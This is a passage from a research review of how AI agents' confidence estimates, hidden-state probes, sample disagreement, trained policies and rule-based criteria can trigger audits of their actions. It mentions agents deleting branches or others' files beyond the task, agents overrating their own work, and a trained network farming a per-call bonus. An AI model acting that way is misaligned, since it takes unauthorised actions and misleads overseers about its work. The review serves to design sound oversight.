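
The trigger also separates failures from successes poorly. After standard review, the estimates for the two groups overlapped almost completely, so a 70% threshold would also have triggered audits of about 28% of the successful tasks. Auditing 28% of tasks at random would have caught about as many failures.

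Raising the threshold to 90% would increase coverage, but mostly by auditing more work overall. Coverage would increase less for Gemini 3 Pro, because nearly all of the estimates it gave after finishing the work were close to 100%, whether or not it had succeeded.

At these failure rates, the builder hardly needs an estimate for each task. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of the time, so with the audit costs assumed in the earlier examples, an audit would pay for itself whenever a bad patch would lose more than about $1.50. Estimates for each task matter more when an agent usually succeeds, because most audits of its work would be wasted.

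### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

In their fault-finding prompt, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for problems such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. This lowered all three models' estimates by 12 to 15 points on average. It also narrowed the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 66 to 53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

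One task concerned an identifier missing from the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer rated the patch 85% likely to be correct because it handled the identifier the same way the program handled similar ones. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that the code preparing the output would still omit the field. It rated the patch 25% likely to be correct, and the patch failed.

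Not all of the improvement came from finding faults like this. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failures. This improved calibration but not discrimination, as measured by AUROC. Fitting a curve from the model's ordinary estimates to actual results did much better, reducing the gap to 1 point. A builder using this model could get roughly the same coverage as the fault-finding prompt by raising the threshold on ordinary estimates by about 12 points.

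The other two models may have become somewhat better at telling their failures from their successes. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a larger trial could show that these models also lowered their estimates about equally on both.

The fault-finding review cost $0.52 per task, and the standard one cost $0.23. Both are too expensive to use only as a trigger for further checks, because the agent has to inspect the finished patch to produce its estimate. In practice, either review would be a first audit that decides which patches go to a person or a stronger model, and the builder would have to count its cost on every task.

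Using a different model as the reviewer is not a reliable remedy either. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches at 74% on average and Gemini 3 Pro's at 51%, whereas Gemini 3 Pro rated its own at 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's at 91%. Both models were overconfident regardless of which one wrote the code. Agreement between models was also misleading. In advance estimates, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the fault-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Disagreement between reviewers might therefore be a useful trigger for an audit, but agreement would be a poor reason to skip one.

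### When failed attempts cost money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models mostly don't distrust their own estimates. An overconfident agent that did might still make good decisions.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from a test set called BigCodeBench. Before each task, the researchers asked the model for its chance of solving it in one attempt, and warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". They switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason privately might have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were not generally better at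 predicting their own success, but within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks more accurately.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code passed the tests, lost $1 if the code failed, and earned nothing if it declined. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that always correctly predicted whether it would succeed would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. The model could see its earlier offers, decisions and results, and was told to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence.

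In nearly every decision, the model accepted if its estimate was above a threshold and declined otherwise. These choices were roughly rational for a cautious agent that believed its estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. As in Ding and colleagues' test with the boxes, the models' main weakness was in estimating the probabilities rather than in acting on them.

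Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its estimates ranked the tasks no better than before, but it could already tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent and had been accepting too many contracts to benefit. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed above the true success rate of 50%. In effect, it had raised the confidence it required before accepting a contract, as a builder would do for an agent known to be overconfident. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially.

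This suggests giving an agent a record of its past results to help it decide when to call an audit, though some models will not use it. The experiment supplied the correct result after every accepted contract, which a deployed agent rarely gets. Random audits could supply some of these results. The tasks may also have been unusually easy to rank, because Barkan and colleagues chose them from tasks that either all of the original models solved or all of them failed.

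Barkan and colleagues' third experiment is closer to an agent's normal work. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. They told the models that the experiment was evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not success on the tasks.

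All ten models were still overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Just four models ranked tasks significantly better with their estimates after submission than with their estimates after the first tool call. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. At first this improved their predictions, because confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and their AUROC dropped below where it had started. Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fall during the work. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent whose prompt mentioned signs of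 confusion. A trigger that watches for changes in confidence would therefore need testing in the same setup it will run in.

Several Sonnet models ranked their results significantly better when asked again after submission than they had in the final steps. For these models, a harness could collect the estimate after the agent submits its work and before anyone accepts it, although an audit at that point would be too late to stop any harmful command the agent had already run.

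### Training an agent to report its chances

Prompts can change how an agent uses its ability to judge itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara tested whether training could improve that ability. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent gave its next action and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the attempt would eventually succeed.

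Hathidara trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The agent made six attempts at each task, and every confidence report was scored against the outcome of the attempt in which it was made. The basic reward for a report was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If an attempt fails, a report of 90% earns 0.19 and a report of 20% earns 0.96. An agent earns the most on average by reporting its true probability of success. Hathidara tried four variants, with extra terms to stop the reports from collapsing to one value or to balance successes against failures, and a control that rewarded only correct formatting of the report.

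| Measure on ALFWorld | Before training | Format-only control | After confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Average gap between confidence and results | 42 points | 43 points | 5–12 points |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The reduction in the gap is large, but an agent could close most of the gap just by learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failing attempts last longer, and training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The rise in AUROC is smaller but is better evidence that confidence had become more informative. The control did not produce a comparable gain, so practice at writing the number in the right format doesn't explain the rise.

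The improvement could have come from the agent better recognising which tasks are hard, or from better noticing when a particular attempt is going badly. To isolate the second ability, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain in any variant. The trained agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it tends to fail, but it was no better at noticing when a particular attempt was failing.

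This limits how an audit trigger could use the trained signal. The signal could help decide at the start whether to send a difficult task to a stronger model, but it would be much less useful for picking out a bad attempt at a task the agent usually completes. On TextWorld, another text simulation, training did seem to make the signal better at comparing attempts in the first few steps, but Hathidara could not establish whether this was because of the confidence reward or because the agent left out fewer reports.

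#### Counting steps instead

Hathidara compared the agent's stated confidence with a rule that uses only how far into the attempt a step comes, rating later steps as more likely to belong to a failure. In comparisons of all steps from different attempts at the same task, the rule had an AUROC of 0.750, while the untrained agent's stated confidence had 0.651. For a larger version of the model, the figures were 0.683 and 0.653. Even after confidence training, the smaller model's stated confidence reached only 0.61 to 0.69 on this comparison.

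Step count can help predict failure because a successful attempt ends when it reaches the goal, while a failing one continues. A harness can count steps with almost no computation, so any trigger based on stated confidence should predict failure better than step count does before anyone adopts it.

The step count also predicted failure no better than chance over the first three steps, because attempts that would end early had not yet ended. A rule such as "audit any attempt that passes 20 steps" would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that makes a destructive mistake on its second command. It would also have missed the branch deletion in Anthropic's log, which came after a few steps.

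Stated confidence also provides information about failure that the step count does not. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task and step number, so that the count could not distinguish them, the untrained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.633. A builder could use both, for instance by auditing long attempts and those with unusually low confidence for their length.

This study's evidence is fairly narrow. Each variant had one training run, and the comparison of attempts before training used only 20 tasks that had both a success and a failure. The models are also small and date from 2024, and the smaller one completed only a fifth of its tasks. A frontier agent that succeeds most of the time might learn either more or less from the same training.

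### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models complete many more tasks, but several remain overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then to score their own work from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with the share of hidden tests that the program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their scores had little relation to their test results.

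GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. On several runs, it gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 on runs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

Claude Opus 5 had less room to overrate itself because its programs passed 96.8% of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also least cautious on a particularly hard program, the source code of the PHP language. Both models recognised that their work on it had gone badly but guessed a score of about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. A trigger set at 70% might not have fired, even though both attempts had almost completely failed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe this as a preliminary study. Their main experiments include the newer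 GPT-6 Astra but measure how well agents predict and control their running time, not their success.

In one mathematics test, a model ranked its chances of success fairly well but greatly overestimated them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability, then worked on them for about three weeks with access to computation, the web and separate copies of itself as reviewers. After the researchers removed unclear questions and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's average prediction was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%).

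Even so, the AUROC was 0.714, higher than any of the three models achieved in Kaddour and colleagues' main comparison. The 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more included 4 of the 9 successes. These estimates would have helped a mathematician choose where to spend a limited budget, as long as they were not taken at face value.

As an audit trigger, the 70% threshold would have worked little better here than choosing attempts at random. It would have selected the 61 of 87 attempts (70%) with estimates below 70%, which included 58 of the 78 failures (74%). A random selection of the same size would have included about 70% of the failures. Of the 26 attempts rated at 70% or higher, 20 also failed, so any check worth running on the lower-rated attempts would have been worth running on these too.

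On everyday command-line tasks, the overconfidence is smaller but still present. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. The small models' estimates were the least reliable guide to when to call in a stronger model, which is what the builder of a cheap agent would most like to know.

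A confidence threshold set for one model may not suit another, even when both report the same confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a short quiz on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97.1% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.3%, so Gemini made more than five times as many errors. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but reported only 89% confidence. A harness that audited every answer with confidence below 90% could have used many of its audits on Fable 5 while missing Gemini's errors. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three versions, and involved no long task, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size.

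### From whole tasks to single actions

These studies mostly measure whether an agent can predict the outcome of a whole task, but a trigger for checks must select individual actions. Suppose a task takes 20 actions, each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and any mistake makes the task fail. The task then succeeds about 36% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.2-Codex's rate on SWE-bench Pro. An agent that reported 36% would be perfectly calibrated about the task, but its report could not be used to decide which of the 20 actions to audit. Hathidara's reports came at every step, but they also predicted the final outcome, not whether the next action was right.

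Measuring whole-task success can also miss the harm that an audit should prevent. Coding tests check whether the final program works, so an agent could pass them after deleting somebody else's files, and these experiments would count the attempt as a success. In Anthropic's log, the agents that went too far were often making good progress towards the goal. High confidence in completing the task would have been reasonable, but it would not have shown that the action was authorised.

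In all of these experiments, a researcher or the surrounding software asked for the estimate. Barkan and colleagues interrupted the agent after every tool call, and Kaddour and colleagues ran an agent whose only job was to make the estimate. A deployed agent that decides for itself when to call an audit has to raise the question unprompted. It might answer "60%" if asked about a deletion, but never ask itself. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well such an agent would do, particularly when their instructions warned the tested agent about costly mistakes.

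A harness can avoid part of this problem by requesting a number before every action, as Hathidara's did. The builder then chooses the threshold and can test it against the agent's record. But the request may change how the agent works, which is one reason Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved their later estimates into separate turns.

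## Experiments on triggers taken from the model's own signals

An agent's stated confidence is a weak trigger for a check, at least when it comes from prompting alone, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Activity inside the model's network before it answers might work better, as might disagreement between several attempts at the same step. A builder can also skip the estimate and train the model directly on when to call the check. Most experiments on these methods concern tools such as calculators and search engines. Their results may not carry over to audits of reasoning, because a model can often detect that it lacks a fact but may not detect that it has misread a request.

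### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tasks that tests whether agents call tools only when they need them. Some tasks require a calculation, some require knowing a fact, and some require following a long procedure without losing track. Each kind comes at three levels of difficulty. Most models can do the easy tasks unaided, such as adding 20 and 20 or naming the capital of France. Models sometimes succeed on medium tasks without a tool. They almost always fail hard tasks without one; these include trillion-scale arithmetic, facts about invented places, and tracing a program through 20 iterations.

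The main test used 2,250 tasks, divided equally among the three levels, and six open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. With neutral instructions, each model made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, about two per task.

Sun and colleagues first tried to reduce tool calls by changing the prompt. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary", probably the wording a developer would try first, saved an average of 0.06 calls per task. Telling them that tools were expensive saved 0.46 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, because the models also dropped calls they needed. On hard tasks, this prompt saved only 0.35 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points.

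They then told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This helped somewhat on easy tasks, where it more than halved the accuracy Qwen3-14B lost per call saved under the "expensive" prompt, but the loss on hard tasks was still about five times as large. The two Llama models did much worse. Under neutral instructions, reasoning first cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the models wrote that they would call a tool and then never issued a valid call. An agent told to consider whether it needs an audit might fail in the same way.

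#### The probe

Sun and colleagues' own method uses the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. They then trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a probability of failure.

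The probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on the test tasks. With only 90 training tasks, every probe scored above 0.81.

The software turns the prediction into a decision by writing the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probability of failure is above a threshold, the software writes that the model needs a tool. Otherwise, it writes that the model can solve the task directly. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

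With a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average across the six models. The average conceals a large loss for one of them:

| Model | Accuracy with neutral prompt | Accuracy with probe | Calls with neutral prompt | Calls with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |

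Sun and colleagues also compared the probe with three signals closer to stated confidence, using Qwen3-4B and the same opening sentences. The first was a confidence score from 0 to 100. The second, "self-ask", was the probability the model assigned to "No" when asked whether it could do the task without tools. The third was the probability that its reply would begin with a tool call.

| Signal | Accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task | Accuracy at 0.45–0.52 calls per task |
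|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Self-ask | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Chance of starting with a tool call | 85.6% | 78.4% |
| Stated confidence | no such setting | 82.4% |

The table has a gap for stated confidence because the model gave the same score to so many tasks. The three lowest cutoffs all produced 1.025 calls per task, more than the model made with a neutral prompt. The same problem is more severe for the agent that reports 92% on everything, because no threshold can separate its actions.

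The probe may be recognising questions that look hard, such as multiplications with twelve-digit numbers. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At similar numbers of calls, the second probe reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original. The original therefore seems to capture something about the particular model's abilities, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may still rely partly on surface cues. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model "knows" it needs a tool in any strong sense, because a classifier can extract information from a network that the network itself doesn't use.

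The results were weaker on ordinary search questions. Without retraining, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts, a retrained probe cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%, a difference of seven questions. However, a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches to 367 without a probe and with no loss of accuracy.

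An audit trigger could use the same method. The builder would label past actions as right or wrong and train a probe on the model's hidden states from just before each action. This would require access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API don't usually provide.

### Turning stated doubt into a second look

A builder who can see only the model's text could ask the model to explain its confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose an action at each step, rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and explain what it was unsure about. The rating and explanation stayed in the agent's context, so they could affect later steps.

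If the confidence fell below a threshold, the software held the action back and asked the agent to address its own concerns. The agent produced three new proposals, each with up to three rounds of revision. The software grouped identical actions, added up the confidence in each group and ran the action with the highest total. For example, if the agent proposed going to the shelf twice, with confidence of 0.8 and 0.7, and examining the desk once, with confidence of 0.9, it would go to the shelf. This is a same-model audit before the action, which the harness triggers based on the agent's stated confidence.

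One task was to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent found the bowl on a desk but didn't find a lamp. It proposed looking around again, with a confidence of 0.8, and explained that this was unlikely to help because it still didn't know where the lamp was. The reflection led it to search elsewhere, and it finished within ten steps. A standard agent kept examining the desk and moving the bowl until it ran out of steps.

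Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared their method with several others on 140 simulated household tasks and 140 simulated shopping tasks:

| Method | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Simple reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote over six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in context, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
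| Reflection when confidence was low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both parts together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting only when confidence was low did better than reflecting at every step, but the two versions also reflected differently. The every-step version only asked the model to check its action, while the triggered version used the agent's explanation and several new proposals. The improvement could therefore come from the better review, so it doesn't show that low confidence identifies the right steps. A fairer comparison would run the full reflection on the same number of randomly chosen steps, which none of the baselines did.

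A separate test on the household tasks varied the threshold. With the full history in the agent's context, the results were:

| Threshold | Steps that triggered reflection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the number of reflections, from about 1,000 to about 2,100. The agent completed six more tasks out of 140, or one more for roughly every 180 extra reflections. The number of reflections probably jumped because the model tends to report a few round numbers. In practice, the builder could check about a third of the steps or most of them, with almost nothing in between.

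Reflection also caused some failures. The combined method completed 20 of the 51 tasks that the agent without reflection had failed (39%), but it failed 5 of the 89 tasks that agent had completed (6%). The paper's main text gives these rates as 14.3% and 3.6% because it divides by all 140 tasks. In one of the 5 tasks, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but low confidence triggered a reflection. The agent then began to wonder whether the pen was a pencil, wandered off, and ran out of steps.

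Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also found that confidence often rose more during reflection on tasks the agent later failed than on tasks it completed. Successful runs usually began with high confidence, which left little room for it to rise, but in some failing runs reflection made the agent more confident in a bad plan. A harness should therefore not treat a rise in confidence after self-review as proof that the action is safe.

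#### When the signal arrives

Confidence is more informative near the end of a task than earlier. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded an agent's confidence with each tool call and found that it predicted failure only weakly until the agent was close to finishing. This held whether the agent reported its confidence with the call, just before it, or in a separate query afterwards. Similarly, in the household tasks, confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.91 for agents that never reflected, while the lowest confidence at any step had an AUROC of 0.67. By the last step, an agent can often see whether it has succeeded, but any destructive command has already run.

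The agent's latest action can also distort the signal. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search tools systematically increase overconfidence. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as evidence that its answer is right. Running code has a different effect because the agent can see from errors that something is wrong. An agent that has just read several web pages may therefore be less likely to ask for an audit, even if the pages were irrelevant. The builder could set a higher threshold after searches than after code runs, but would have to test how much higher.

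### Disagreement between samples

A harness can also detect a model's uncertainty without a self-report, by sampling the next action several times and checking whether the samples differ. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate websites. Its method, CATTS, treats the sampled actions as votes and uses more computation only when the vote is close.

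They measure closeness by the margin between the two most popular actions and by entropy, which is zero when all the votes agree and rises as they spread out. Suppose the harness samples ten actions. If nine are to click "Save" and one is to click "Cancel", the margin is 80 percentage points and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the votes split five, four and one, the margin is 10 points and the entropy is 1.36 bits. A trigger that fires when the margin is below 30 points would fire only on the second vote.

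Adding computation to every step soon stopped helping on long tasks. CATTS improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% across three sets of web tasks, and used fewer tokens than adding computation to every step. It uses the extra computation to help choose an action, but a harness could use the same trigger to call a separate reviewer.

Sampling takes extra computation because the harness needs several proposals at a step to detect disagreement. A more serious problem is that samples from one model share its misreadings. If an agent takes "old branches" to include the remote ones, all ten samples may propose the same deletion, and the unanimous vote will make it look safe.

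### Training the decision to call

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to decide when to call a check, without a threshold on any separate signal. The agent then learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, which may not be what the builder wanted.

*Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student course report by Srinivasan, shows this in a very simple setting. Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, on synthetic tasks. At each step, the network could think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. Without the right tools, it had a 90% chance of success on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With them, it almost always succeeded. A correct answer earned 1 point.

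| Reward design | Calls per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1.32 | 99.7% |
| Charge of 0.05 per call | 1.00 | 98.5% |
| Charge of 0.10 per call | 0.81 | 97.5% |
| Charge of 0.50 per call | 0.22 | 72.7% |
| Charge of 1.00 per call | 0 | 53.5% |
| Bonus of 0.10 per suitable call | 8.1 | 98.0% |

The network learned a rule much like the audit rule. With no penalty for calls, it used tools on almost every task. At a penalty of 0.10, it stopped using them on easy tasks, where a tool raised the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points. At 0.50 it used them only on hard tasks, and at 1.00 it never used them.

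Srinivasan intended the bonus to teach the network which tool to use. But the environment gave the bonus every time, even for repeated calls. The penalty for each step was only 0.01, so a repeated call added a net 0.09 to the reward. The network made an average of 8.1 calls per task before answering, close to the ten-step limit. Accuracy stayed at 98%, so a builder who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. An agent rewarded for each audit could likewise learn to request audits of trivial steps.

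The network's input also included each task's difficulty, whereas a real agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

#### Penalising calls without rewarding quick mistakes

Penalizing calls is harder with language models. A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and rewards each attempt according to how its score compares with the average. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Act Wisely* why adding a correctness score and a smaller score for avoiding calls can go wrong. If avoiding calls counts for a lot, a wrong answer with few calls can score as well as a right answer with many, and the model learns to skip calls it needs. The model keeps making needless calls if avoiding them counts for little, because the difference in score between right and wrong answers far outweighs the penalty.

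Their method, HDPO, calculates the two scores separately. The first compares all the attempts on correctness. The second compares only the correct attempts, so a wrong answer gets no credit for making few calls. It gives 1 for no calls, 1/2 for one call, 1/3 for two, and so on. HDPO adjusts each score relative to its own average and spread before combining them, with a weight of 0.15 on the second. The second score has little effect early in training, because few attempts are correct, but it matters more as the model improves.

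Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images and can run code or search. In their most striking comparison, Metis used tools at a rate of 2%, against 98% for a model trained the same way but without the second score. Metis was also more accurate on all five benchmarks in the comparison, by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to fewer distracting tool results.

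They also tried a heavier penalty weight of 0.20. Accuracy was lower than at 0.15 on all five benchmarks, which they attribute to the model skipping calls it needed. Even with the weight moderately wrong, accuracy was still higher than with no penalty on four of the five.

HDPO has a less obvious drawback for audits. An audit of a correct action returns "pass" and changes nothing, so among correct attempts, those without an audit always score better. Suppose an agent chooses between one audit and none, tries each equally often, and has a reviewer that catches 60% of errors. HDPO's formulas favour the audit if the agent is wrong 20% of the time without one, but favour skipping it if the agent is wrong 10% of the time. The result is the same whether an error loses $5 or $1,000, because the correctness score records only right or wrong. To account for the size of the loss, a builder would have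 to include it in the reward.

#### Rewarding only the calls that a task needs

*LocalAgent* (2026) trains the decision to call a verifier, so it is closer to an audit than Metis is. The system checks fine-grained consistency between instances, and many cases don't need the verifier. Each training case is labelled as needing the verifier, not needing it, or "uncertain". The model gets a reward for calling the verifier on cases that need it, a smaller reward on uncertain cases, and a small penalty on the rest. Skipping the call brings a penalty on cases that need it and a reward on cases that don't. Failed, repeated or malformed calls get the lowest reward whatever the label, which should prevent the reward farming that Srinivasan saw.

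This design requires a person or model to decide in advance which cases need a check and label them. The "uncertain" label allows for borderline cases, but the agent can learn only from errors that the labels cover. If the labeler overlooks cases that the agent confidently misreads, training will teach the agent to skip checks on them.

Training on examples alone may not be enough either. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that used a tool when the model had needed one and answered directly when it hadn't. Tool calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. They note that other ways of training on examples might work better.

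### From missing facts to confident errors

When2Tool's invented places are the clearest case of a need that a model can detect, because the name is unfamiliar and the model cannot have learned the answer. The missing desk lamp was similar, because the agent could say what it lacked. In the branch deletion, nothing seemed to be missing, because the agent had misunderstood what the user meant.

When2Tool's procedural tasks are a closer match for audits. A model tracing a long program has all the information it needs and still makes mistakes, so a probe that predicts these failures must be detecting something other than a missing fact. But the probe could be relying on the program's length, and that clue is absent when the action is a short, ordinary command. The headline AUROC also combines all three kinds of task, so it doesn't measure how well the probe works on procedural tasks alone.

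Even so, a probe might detect some errors that the agent would report with high confidence, since a probe did better than stated confidence on Qwen3-4B. To test this, a builder would need many labelled examples of confident errors. If one action in 50 is wrong, the builder would have to review about 4,500 actions to find 90 errors, and perhaps only some of those would be confident. Misreadings like the one about the branches may be rarer still.

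The reflection experiments are more relevant because the agent checks an action before it runs, but their trigger still misses errors the model is confident about. The tool experiments are most useful for showing how agents decide when to call a tool. They show that a model can have a usable signal and still call at the wrong times, and that the reward can raise or lower the number of calls.

### A direct test of under-calling

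A direct test of under-calling would let an agent decide when to request an audit and would record, at every step, its confidence, whether it requested an audit, and whether its proposed action was wrong. None of the experiments above records all three. In the reflection study, the harness triggered the check, and in *Last Step Matters* the agent reported its confidence but had no audit to call. A search of arXiv found no other study that clearly records all three for agents.

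Two studies of question answering come close to directly testing a trigger based on the model's own signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) strengthens or suppresses a model's internal confidence signals to see whether it declines to answer more or less often. That tests whether confidence drives a decision, but declining to answer is different from asking for a review. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) studies requests for help, and its title describes models asking too often. If it records the model's confidence with each request, it would be the closest to a direct test, although answering a question is very different from running a command.

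The three records matter because an agent can request too few audits for two reasons that need different remedies. Suppose an agent proposes 100 wrong actions. It rates 70 of them at 70% confidence or higher and requests an audit for 3 of those. It rates the other 30 lower and requests an audit for 12. In the remaining 18 low-confidence cases, the agent had doubts and went ahead anyway. A rule in the harness that audits every action rated below 70% would cover these cases and raise the share of wrong actions audited from 15% to 33%. It would miss the 67 unaudited cases where the agent was confident. Auditing any of those would take a trigger that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

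Asking for a confidence rating in such a test may remind the agent to check, so researchers should omit the question in some runs and see whether the agent requests fewer audits. They would also need a strong reviewer to examine at least a random sample of the actions for which the agent requested no audit.

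## Experiments on checks that fire by rule, whatever the agent's confidence

A harness can call an audit based on what an action does, however sure the agent is. Such a rule covers confident errors as well as hesitant ones, but only in the classes of action the builder has listed. Broader classes let fewer errors through unchecked but cause more needless audits.

### Criteria that depend on the action

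An action is an obvious candidate for an audit if it changes something, is irreversible, goes beyond the task, affects other people, or relies on a value the agent guessed. Software can test for some of these properties much more reliably than others.

The easiest condition to test is whether an action changes state, meaning anything outside the agent's conversation, such as a file, a database record or somebody's inbox. If each tool does one job, the builder can mark the tools that write. This is harder to test in coding agents because a single tool runs every command. For example, the commands that list and delete local branches both begin with `git branch`, so the harness has to read the options too.

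Whether an action can be undone depends on the environment as well as the command. A deleted file is easy to restore if it was committed to git, but may be impossible to recover if the agent created it an hour ago and never committed it. A harness that can't inspect the environment has to treat whole classes of action, such as deletions, payments and messages, as irreversible, so it will audit some harmless ones.

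Whether an action stays within the task depends on what the user asked for. A builder can turn part of this limit into a rule by listing the folders, servers and accounts the agent may touch. A rule confining the agent to the developer's own machine would have stopped the branch deletion. Without such a list, a person or a model has to compare the action with the request, and may misread the request just as the agent did.

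A harness can sometimes detect from the data that an action would affect other people. For example, it can look up who owns a job or who last edited a document, and count the recipients of a message.
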